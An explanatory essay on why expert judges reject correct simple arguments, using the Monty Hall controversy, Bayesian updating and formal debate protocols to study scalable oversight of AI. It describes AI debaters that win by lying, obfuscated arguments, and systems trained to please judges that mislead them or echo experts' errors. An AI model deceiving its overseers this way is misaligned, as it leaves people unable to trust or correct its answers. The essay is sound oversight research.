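# Why expert judges reject correct simple arguments, and what that means for oversight by debate

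## A correct answer that mathematicians rejected, and the idea of oversight by debate

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle named after the host of the game show *Let's Make a Deal*. Its solution takes a few lines and needs no mathematics beyond counting cases. When a magazine printed that solution in 1990, close to a thousand people with doctorates wrote in to reject it. The episode bears on debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. Debate can only work if judges tend to side with the truth once someone has argued for it well, and in this case well-qualified readers rejected a correct answer that was printed with its reasons.

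### The puzzle and its short solution

A car is behind one of three closed doors, and a goat is behind each of the other two. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door, say door 3, and shows a goat. He then offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. In the standard version, the host must always open an unpicked door with a goat behind it and must always offer the switch. Should the contestant switch?

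Most people say it makes no difference, because two doors remain and the car could be behind either. In fact switching doubles the chance of winning. To see why, go through the places the car could be, given that the contestant has picked door 1:

- Car behind door 1: the host opens door 2 or door 3, and switching loses.
- Car behind door 2: the host cannot open door 1 (the contestant has it) or door 2 (it hides the car), so he opens door 3, and switching wins.
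- Car behind door 3: the host has to open door 2, and switching wins.

The three cases are equally likely, so switching wins two times in three. The odds are the same once the host has opened door 3, provided he picks at random when he has two goats to choose from. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time, so the probability of both is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3, so the probability of both is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car.

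This is a *simple argument*, meaning one short enough for the judge to follow and check every step. The wrong answer has a simple argument too. One of the letters, retold in Behavioral Scientist's *Why You Should Always Switch*, asked readers to picture a race between three equally matched horses. If horse 3 drops dead during the race, horses 1 and 2 each have an even chance, and nobody gains by moving a bet from one to the other. That reasoning is correct for horses, because the bet doesn't affect which horse dies, but the host's choice of door does depend on the contestant's pick. The critics had correctly solved a similar puzzle, in which the host opens one of the two unpicked doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* explains that the odds would then be even.

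### The letters

Marilyn vos Savant, whom the *Guinness Book of World Records* had listed for the highest IQ, gave the right answer in her weekly *Parade* magazine column in September 1990. She estimated that she received 10,000 letters in response, the great majority disagreeing with her, according to Tierney (1991), in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a front-page *New York Times* report. Close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed by people with PhDs, and many were on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, told her "You blew it!" and argued that once one door is known to lose, there is no reason for either remaining door to be likelier, so each has probability 1/2. He added that the public's lack of mathematical skill worried him. After she had defended her answer in print, E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown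 University wrote to ask how many "irate mathematicians" were needed to get her to change her mind.

The letters can't tell us what share of mathematicians got the problem wrong. People who agree with a magazine column seldom write in to say so, and a letter writer's PhD could be in any field. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2017), who owned vos Savant's columns, raised this doubt. Of the letters from universities, 65% were against her answer, but the columns gave no breakdown by field, and the few mathematicians this reader had asked at the time all answered correctly. The letters do show that some mathematics professors, with the argument in front of them and time to think, were sure enough of a false answer to sign their names to it.

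The critics' one possible excuse is that the puzzle, as printed, did not say that the host must always open a door and offer the switch. Monty Hall noticed this when Tierney visited him, and exploited it by offering the switch only when his guest had already picked the car, so that switching always lost. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard statistician, told Tierney that strictly speaking nobody can answer the question as worded without knowing the host's motives. Vos Savant accepted the point but said her critics had never raised it, and the letters seem to support her. Sachs's argument, for example, takes no account of the host's rules.

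### What changed minds

*Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) describes the explanations vos Savant tried in successive columns. She began with a game of a million doors, in which the host opens every door except the contestant's and one other. Next she tried a shell game with a pea, and a table listing every arrangement. The replies were, if anything, ruder. She then described a visitor who arrives on stage after the host has opened his door, knows nothing of what happened before, and so really does face even odds. Finally she asked mathematics teachers to have their classes play the game 400 times, 200 without switching and 200 with, and count the wins.

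Counting the results of repeated trials seems to have done much to persuade people, though nobody recorded which explanation persuaded which critic. Tierney reports trials in more than 1,000 schools, with tens of thousands of students reaching vos Savant's conclusion. Tierney played the game at Hall's dining table and won four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by switching. Many of the academic critics eventually changed their minds, though most never wrote to say so. Sachs did, and told Tierney it had been "an intense professional embarrassment". Abakcus' *marilyn vos savant was right all along* reports that agreement with her rose over two years from 8% to 56% among general readers and from 35% to 71% among academics. The 35% fits the 65% of university letters against her, so these figures are probably shares of letters. If so, they mix people who changed their minds with people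 writing for the first time.

People who change their answer may still not have understood the argument. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, reviewed 26 articles reporting experiments on the puzzle. Across several cultures, between 79% and 87% of people stay with their first door. More people switch when there are more doors, but most of those asked for the odds still said fifty-fifty. People also switch more often after playing many rounds, but in the studies with feedback they never ended up switching every time, as anyone who had understood the solution would.

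The most famous doubter was Paul Erdős, one of the best-known mathematicians of the twentieth century. The story comes from his friend Andrew Vazsonyi, whose fullest version is in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist* (Vazsonyi, 1999). It is more complicated than the usual retelling, in which Erdős refused to believe the answer until he saw a computer simulation. When Erdős visited him in 1995, Vazsonyi mentioned the puzzle and its answer, expecting to move on to something else. Erdős said that the answer was impossible and that switching should make no difference. Vazsonyi showed him a decision tree, a diagram that lays out each case with its probability, but Erdős asked for a plain explanation. Vazsonyi replied that only people who knew about decision trees could understand the solution, and told him to go and listen to his music. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and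 demanded the reason. Vazsonyi apologised and said he had no common-sense explanation. A simulation of 100,000 games left Erdős "reluctantly convinced", but he still objected that he did not understand why. Some days later he telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it and he now understood.

In a shorter telling, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi says simply that the simulation convinced Erdős. Both accounts rest on Vazsonyi's memory. Neither quite shows a great mathematician refusing a clear proof, because Vazsonyi could not explain the proof he presented. He admits in *Which Door has the Cadillac?* (2003) that in 1999 he had no real insight into the problem and just trusted the tree. Erdős did dismiss a correct answer on sight, and a correct derivation did not persuade him. But he also kept asking for a reason, as we would want a judge to do,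 and he changed his mind for good when somebody gave him one he could use.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

This matters for AI because people cannot always check an AI system's work. If a person can do a task, such as labelling a photograph, a system can learn by copying. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip, people can rate the system's attempts and it can learn to earn high ratings. But as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain in *AI safety via debate*, some answers have flaws too subtle for the rater to find, and ratings then reward whatever looks right. A system trained this way could mislead people without intending to, because nothing in its training separates what is true from what people approve of.

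Researchers call the search for a remedy *scalable oversight*, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as helping a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. One such remedy is debate, which Irving and colleagues introduce with the board game Go. A novice shown a single move by a champion program cannot tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

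In a debate, the moves are statements. Both systems receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whichever side said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins more often, usually by having a model play against itself. Because human judging is slow and expensive, a separate model can learn to predict the verdicts and replace the judge in most rounds. After training, users can take the opening answer without holding a debate, because by then it ought to be able to withstand one.

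The 2018 proposal gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, but Bob regains it by replying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of attack that two strong opponents thought worth pursuing, not the full list of considerations for and against each place. Under idealised assumptions, the proposal proves how much such short exchanges can settle. The judge in this example readily changes his mind each time he hears a relevant fact.

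In this original form, the two systems choose their own answers and may agree. Experiments usually assign the answers instead, so that an *honest side* has to defend the correct answer and a *dishonest side* has to defend an incorrect one. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser is assigned either the right or the wrong answer and argues for it before the judge. The judge can question the adviser, but there is no opponent with the knowledge and incentive to expose a bad argument. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is presumably the reason. Vazsonyi's conversation with Erdős roughly resembled a consultancy in which the adviser had the right answer but didn't argue for it very well.

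### Is a lie harder to tell than to refute?

The whole proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They call this an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A small game shows why it might hold. Two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and the honest player answers that grass would also show green just above or below. Each lie has to fit more of the picture than the last, until the argument comes down to a pixel the judge can look at. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, the honest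 player usually won.

The judge in that game has no prior opinion about the photograph, so showing that a statement is false also convinces the judge. In the Monty Hall dispute, one sentence about the host's choice of door was enough to refute Sachs, but vos Savant printed versions of it repeatedly and letters disagreeing with her kept arriving. "AI safety via debate", the 2018 proposal, considers the case where Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, and notes that Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. It names belief bias, the habit of judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable, and leaves open whether people are good enough judges.

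Irving and Askell address that open question in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argue that whether debate works depends on facts about human reasoning that machine-learning research cannot supply, and they propose learning those facts through experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. It could help a biased judge reach better verdicts than he would alone, provided he adjusts when someone points out his biases. But if a judge accepts misleading evidence and will not listen to an explanation of what is wrong with it, the debaters have a reason to supply more. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it, though they call this an intuition and allow that the threshold could vary widely between questions. They also warn that knowing a subject may be quite different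 from judging arguments about it well.

In one of their own trials, two debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but had no idea what the judge was thinking, so never addressed it. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

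### Three judges who are easy to confuse

A judge's *prior* is the probability they give to an answer before hearing any argument. Suppose that before a debate on the Monty Hall problem, three people say switching makes no difference. An experimenter who writes down only their answers has recorded the same mistake three times, even though the people may differ in most other ways, including in their priors.

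One judge has not been told that the host knows where the car is. Her prior is close to a guess, and during the debate she will struggle to decide which side to believe about things she cannot see. Another knows the rules and has a weak opinion. If pressed, he would say that switching and staying are equally likely to win, but he might put the chance that he is wrong at one in three, and he will probably change his mind once somebody shows him the three cases. The last is Sachs in 1990. He knows the rules, knows far more probability theory than most people, and has a short argument of his own. He would perhaps put the chance that vos Savant is right at one in a hundred. (These numbers are only illustrations.) When he meets a proof that switching wins, he concludes that it must contain a mistake. That is a reasonable policy, because most surprising proofs that strangers send to mathematicians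 do contain mistakes.

Success with an uninformed judge is weak evidence that debate would work with Sachs. An uninformed judge needs information, which a debater can often supply in a form that she can check. Sachs already has the information, but he needs to give up a step in his own reasoning that has served him well on many other problems. Some early experiments were closer to his case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) describes human debates from around 2020 that used simple but counterintuitive physics questions, on which a judge may well start with a wrong intuition. However, a layperson's hunch about physics is much weaker than a professor's certainty about probability.

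Experts are the obvious people to judge technical questions, but an AI system that knows more than they do will sometimes be right where they are sure it is wrong. Those are among the occasions when its knowledge would be most useful. A wrong verdict would also affect later answers, because in debate the verdict is also the reward. Systems that lose whenever they contradict a settled expert opinion have a strong incentive to stop contradicting it. If they are free to choose their answers, both may start with the expert's mistaken answer, and the judge would then see no disagreement.

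Debate may fail when the honest side has to overturn an expert's confident wrong belief. How serious this problem is depends on how often the situation arises and on whether a change to the procedure could persuade a judge like Sachs before the verdict instead of months after it.

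## How strong an argument must be to move a confident judge, and when refusing to move is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how much it should take to move a judge as sure as Sachs. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

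new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

A mathematician is judging a debate about a lemma, a minor theorem that her colleagues use to prove bigger ones. One AI system correctly argues that the lemma is false. She initially gives that claim a probability of 5%, so the argument needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to bring her to even odds. If she had started at 1%, it would need 99. Moving her from 5% to 95%, so that she is as sure the lemma is false as she had been that it was true, would take a ratio of 19 × 19, or 361.

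How far an argument should move a judge depends on how much more often she would meet one this convincing for a true claim than for a false one. This ratio can be low even when the argument feels overwhelming.

### What an opponent can add

Suppose a capable system can find an argument this convincing for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The ratio is 3, so her belief should rise from 5% to only about 14%. If her 5% is accurate, then among 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. The system can argue convincingly for 45 of the true ones and 285 of the false ones, so only 45 of the 330 claims with convincing arguments, or about 14%, are true.

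Better arguments from the honest side would hardly help. Even if the system could argue this well for every true claim, her belief would reach only 15%. The problem is the 285 convincing arguments for false claims, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to attack. If the opponent's rebuttals discredit all but 19 of them, the share of false claims with convincing arguments falls from 30% to 2%, the ratio rises to 45, and her belief should reach about 70%. Rebuttals will presumably discredit some good arguments too, but that does less damage. If they discredited half of the good ones, an argument that survived would still raise her belief to 54%.

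All of this depends on the judge recognising sound rebuttals. When the opponent attacks the argument against the lemma and fails, the judge learns something only if she thinks the opponent would have found a real flaw if there were one, and that she would have recognised it. If she recognises only half of the sound rebuttals, 16% of false claims keep a convincing argument. If she recognises none, she learns no more than she would from hearing one side.

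| Sound rebuttals the judge credits | False claims left with a convincing argument | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% | Belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Half | 16% | 5.6 | 23% | 5% |
| All | 2% | 45 | 70% | 31% |

In the last column, a judge who starts at 1% and reasons correctly still ends at only 31%, and gives the verdict to the wrong side. She should change her verdict only if convincing arguments survive for fewer than about one in 110 false claims.

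### The case for stubbornness

If most of the convincing arguments a judge hears are for false claims, she can do well by ignoring them. With no opponent, a mathematician who dismissed all 330 arguments would be right 285 times (86%), without needing to find the mistake in any of them.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a version of this policy for people who can't find the mistake. Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, starts with a friend in business who complained that he could not find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. If an argument is valid, the friend thought, one should accept its conclusion, however unwelcome. Alexander came to think that most people are better off without this skill. He had read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies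 to the rebuttals. Other cranks, whose theories contradicted one another, were nearly as persuasive. He concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, then sounding good is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he had. In terms of Bayes' rule, his likelihood ratio is 1. (*Learned helplessness* is the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failures to control what happens.)

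Alexander limits this advice mainly to fields he knows little about. Our mathematician can tell good arguments about lemmas from bad ones, at least better than he can in ancient history, so her ratio should be well above 1. Her excuse for not moving is instead that her low prior summarises a lot of knowledge, which it would be foolish to throw away whenever somebody clever disagreed with her.

If a judge starts out right about 950 of 1,000 claims and never changes her mind, she will be 95% accurate overall but wrong about all 50 claims on which she needed help. High overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify refusing to move.

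Her 5% might also be too low. If she is overconfident, and a fifth of the claims she puts at 5% turn out to be true, the one-sided argument should take her to 43% and the full debate to 92%. She may also have learned her scepticism from proofs sent in by strangers, and an AI system may have a better record. If a system had contradicted experts many times and been right half the time, she should start near 50% the next time it contradicts one, and a ratio of 3 would then take her to 75%.

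### Arguments that a judge can check

We have a better reply to the stubborn judge when the argument is deductive. If the premises of a deductive argument are true and every step follows, the conclusion has to be true. So if the lemma is true, every deductive argument against it contains a false premise or a bad step. The mathematician can then ask how often she would check a bad argument line by line and miss the mistake, instead of how often bad arguments sound convincing. If the argument is short, she should miss the mistake much less often than bad arguments sound convincing.

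*Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) models a person who receives a report of some evidence from a source that is sometimes wrong. The source's reliability limits how far the report should change the person's belief. If the evidence is decisive, meaning that it always appears when the claim is true and never when it is false, the strength of the report depends only on the source's error rates. A correct proof is decisive evidence. When a judge checks one herself, her own checking is the source, so her error rates determine how strong her result is as evidence.

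Suppose the system has a short proof that passes the judge's check for 90% of true claims, and that for false claims a bad proof gets past her one time in 200. A proof that passes is then 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Seeing one would raise her confidence in the claim from 5% to about 90%, or from 1% to about 65%. She doesn't have to trust the system, because whether a step follows doesn't depend on who wrote it.

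This reply has limits. Sachs ran into one because he had his own short argument for even odds. Someone who checks two arguments with contradictory conclusions and finds no mistake in either must have missed a mistake, so he can't claim an error rate of one in 200 on this question. It makes sense to check both again, but that may not help much if he has the same blind spot each time. Another limit is that many questions experts judge, such as whether a drug is safe, depend on data the judge can't inspect. She then has to rely on the debater's word, or on the opponent's failure to challenge it, so the cap applies.

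### Why people move less than the rule requires

So far the mathematician has at least done the multiplication correctly, but real people often don't. In experiments from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues told people about two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. People then had to estimate how likely it was that this was the mostly red bag.

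Most people answer about 70%, but the correct answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so eight reds and four blues leave four factors of 7/3, or odds of about 30 to 1. An answer of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. People revise in the right direction but use only a quarter of the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up.

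Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, called this *conservatism*. He described people's changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but too small. If our mathematician shrank the evidence from a full debate as much as people did with these 12 chips, the ratio of 45 would have the effect of a ratio of about 2.6, and she would end at 12% instead of 70%.

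People in these experiments didn't care which bag it was, so attachment to an old opinion probably doesn't explain their conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities people were given. An expert with a reputation at stake may have further reasons not to change their mind, such as biased assimilation, the habit of rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes.

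Edwards tried several ways of eliminating this conservatism. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment with four hypotheses and 12 possible observations, in which nobody came close to the certainty that the data justified. He had people state odds instead of probabilities, in case they were reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 1. This reduced the conservatism, but much of it remained. He worried about what this meant for military commanders, and proposed that people should judge how strongly each piece of evidence supported each hypothesis and let a computer combine the judgments.

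The only exception he found was nearly worthless evidence, which people overrated. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this by showing 500 people one card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asking which deck it came from. When the decks were very lopsided, people moved too little. When fewer than three cards in five were of a deck's main suit, they moved too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. Basketball fans predicting a game similarly overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. The paper's explanation is that people know which way to move but only roughly how far, so they settle on something in the middle.

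An argument's strength is harder to put a number on than a playing card's. But if judges treat the two similarly, the honest side has a problem whenever it has a decisive argument and the dishonest side has only several weak ones.

Some of this caution may be justified. Corner and colleagues point out that the experimenters often rigged the draws by feeling for the colour they wanted, so participants were right not to trust them completely. If a participant assumes that the experimenter reports each draw correctly only six times in ten, a red chip should multiply the odds by 1.17 instead of 2.33. The main findings about conservatism also appear in a simulated participant who makes this assumption and follows Bayes' rule exactly. Nobody has shown that the real participants reasoned this way. Still, a judge has at least as much reason to distrust a system that is rewarded for winning.

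### When the same argument moves two people apart

Suspicion can make a judge more confident in her original view after she hears the argument against it, and this need not be irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but the one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

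Jern and colleagues prove that two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, however far apart they start, because they have the same likelihood ratio. Two people can move in opposite directions only if some other factor, such as who is playing white, affects what the evidence means and they hold different beliefs about that factor. In simulations with one such factor and randomly chosen probabilities, the two people moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

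To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues showed 417 participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and then gave them two contradictory test results for a patient. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease in the class that was already more likely, and the other to a rare disease in the other class. Someone following Bayes' rule should dismiss the rare-disease result as a probable error and become surer of the more likely class. When reminded that both tests could not be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less sure. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support".

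Suppose our mathematician has a background belief of this kind. She thinks real counterexamples to lemmas like this one tend to be messy, and that a very neat argument is twice as likely to come from a system trained to please judges as from a real discovery. Then a neat argument has a ratio of one half, and her belief falls from 5% to under 3%. A colleague without that suspicion might find the counterexample more likely after hearing the same argument. Her suspicion is a good reason to check the argument with extra care, but once she has checked it, its neatness should hardly matter, because neatness doesn't make a valid step invalid.

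The philosopher Kevin Dorst identifies a limit to this defence. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, notes that on standard Bayesian assumptions a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later, if they expect to reason well. The debate over the lemma obeys this. Before it starts, the mathematician should expect a 6.4% chance of hearing an argument that survives and takes her to 70%, and a 93.6% chance of hearing one that fails and takes her down to about 0.5%. The average is 5%, where she began. If she can predict that the debate will leave her surer whichever way it goes, no background belief can excuse her on those assumptions. (Dorst himself rejects some of them, and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational.)

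### Telling a reasonable refusal from an error

A judge may reasonably discount an argument against her view, but she would be wrong to discard it entirely or to treat every possible argument as support. Jern and colleagues compare the second mistake to that of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether it lands on red, black or green. An observer who sees only a single refusal can't tell whether it is reasonable.

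One way to tell whether a judge's refusal is reasonable is to have her commit herself before the debate. She writes down her probability, much as the judges did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), and describes an argument that would change her mind. For the lemma, that might be a counterexample small enough to work through by hand. If she hears such an argument and still refuses, she has to name the step she rejects. If she can't, she has to estimate how likely it is that she missed a mistake, and her new probability has to fit that estimate. A judge who started at 1% can reasonably answer "There must be something wrong with it somewhere" if she has moved to 31%, but not if she is still at 1%.

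An experimenter could test this directly by showing some judges a sound argument and others a copy with one bad step. The judges' likelihood ratio is the rate at which they accept the sound version divided by the rate at which they accept the flawed one. If they reject both equally often, the ratio is 1, and the quality of the argument made no difference to their decisions. A simpler test is to ask judges which step is wrong. Sachs would have done badly on it, since his letter did not mention any mistake in vos Savant's argument.

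## What the theory of debate assumes about its judge

Asking a judge which step is wrong is close to how the formal theory of debate already works. One debater sets out an argument in small steps, the other disputes one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. This should suit a judge like Sachs, because he isn't asked whether he believes the conclusion. But the theorems about debate assume that he rules correctly on the disputed step. If he doesn't, the false answer can win, and the systems learn from that result.

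### From a million steps to one

Suppose that Alice, an AI system, reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and Bob, another system, says it is wrong. The judge can't check a million steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a solution that computer scientists have long used in proofs. Alice states what the calculation looked like at its halfway point. If her result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then states the halfway point of that half, and they repeat the process. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, which the judge checks. If Alice's result was right, she can answer truthfully throughout and the last step will be correct, but if it was wrong, Bob can follow the mistake to a step that the judge can see is wrong.

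The main proof in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues shows that, if both debaters play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe.

Alice can also write out the entire calculation at once and let Bob name the line he disputes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to calculate how few bits the judge has to read. If the calculation consists of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. It takes log₂ *s* bits to identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three are the operation's output and its two inputs. For a million operations, that is 23 bits. More generally, for any question that debate can settle efficiently,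 the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result is about how much a judge must read, and it assumes that the judge reads it correctly. Their judge is a machine that looks up whether an output follows from two inputs and never gets this wrong. They leave open how the number of queries would change if people answered some of them.

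Breaking an argument into steps could still help a judge with a wrong belief a lot. Suppose Sachs judged such a debate on the Monty Hall problem. The honest side would write out the three cases, and Sachs would surely accept each one. A clever dishonest side would dispute only the final line, where the honest side concludes that switching wins two times in three. Sachs already believes that the two remaining doors are equally likely, so he would decide wrongly if he had to rule at that point.

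The honest side's best hope is to split the final line further, by asking how often the host would have opened door 3 if the car were behind door 1, and how often if it were behind door 2. Sachs probably has no strong feelings about either question, and the answers (half the time and always) are enough to settle the final line. So debate can overcome a mistaken belief if the splitting ends in claims that the judge gets right and he has to accept what follows from them, but it fails if the splitting stops at a claim that contains the mistake.

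### By definition, the judge is right

Most questions that people care about don't reduce to logical operations. To include human judgement, theorists use an *oracle*, an imaginary black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The task becomes a list of instructions, some of which are to consult the oracle. Theorists define the correct answer as whatever the instructions produce when the oracle answers every question put to it.

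Under this definition, the theorems show that debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by examining every step, even though they examine only one or a few. This greatly reduces the work people have to do, but the theorems don't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and an honest debater without it might have been unable to answer a liar. The main result of "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) is a set of protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, even if the liar's is unlimited. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. However, the protocols require debaters to be able to write out a complete argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end.

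One of the paper's examples shows what the oracle does in practice. A researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so when the system leaves out a study, it has to state the probability that a human rater would say the study was flawed, say three in four. If the opposing system objects, human raters judge whether the study is flawed. The first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

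The raters' agreement therefore decides the point, and the system's job is to predict it. Suppose the study is sound but uses an unfamiliar statistical method that three quarters of raters mistake for an error. The system wins if it predicts "three in four" and loses if it predicts that the raters will see no flaw. The theorem still holds, because it counts an accurate prediction of the raters as honesty. Under this definition, Sachs can't be wrong about any step he is asked to judge.

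The 2023 paper does allow for raters who disagree with one another or change their minds from day to day. The protocol asks for many judgements of the disputed step and takes the average, on the condition that small shifts in the raters' answers can't swing the outcome of the whole task. (The number is constant but not small. Where the outcome moves one for one with the raters' answers, the printed formula gives roughly 20 million judgements. The proof only needed a number that doesn't grow with the task.)

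Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. If each of nine raters independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time, and adding raters raises that percentage. Averaging does not remove a *systematic judge error*, which judges make in the same direction on the same kind of question. If 70% of a profession shares Sachs's mistake, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

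Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the real oracle is likely to be flawed. They leave open whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong about a limited set of questions or a random selection of them. Newer protocols make the same basic assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer, but the proof still uses an oracle. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the oracle's answers again stand for human judgement.

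### Flaws that nobody can find

Theorists have worked more on a different problem, the *obfuscated argument*, which is easy to confuse with a judge's mistaken belief. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know must exist but neither can find.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, and the security of some encryption depends on this. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers below it into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of her statements is false, but he can't show which one without finding a factor. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor. Alice then wins the debate, even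 though the judge has made no mistake.

Better debaters might overcome an obfuscated argument, but a better judge wouldn't help. In the Monty Hall dispute, by contrast, the honest side already knew where the mistake was, and the judge needed to improve.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she is right, she earns a reward that grows with the size of Bob's error.

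Suppose one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same inside that claim, he will be off by about a hundredth. Bob can therefore compete by doubting every claim slightly, without finding the false one, and Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from both of them.

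Bob could use the same general doubt against a correct argument. To prevent this, the theorem requires the honest side's argument to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is reasonably small. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning the claim requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

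A proof is more delicate, because one bad step ruins it. If a proof has *q* steps and needs all of them, ρ equals *q*. That is no obstacle for a simple argument with three steps, but a proof with a thousand would be hopeless, and the paper suggests having computers check the mathematical parts instead. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Its designers chose this deliberately, since they regard rejecting a true claim as a loss of usefulness and accepting a false one as a danger. (The original theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which three additional authors found and corrected. The corrected version is dated July 2026.)

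The protocol still depends just as much on the judge. In the final round, her ruling replaces Bob's estimates as the standard of truth. That round also has the highest stakes, because the available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice can recover what she lost to Bob's false estimates when the judge exposes him. If ρ is 4, the last round is worth more than all the earlier ones together.

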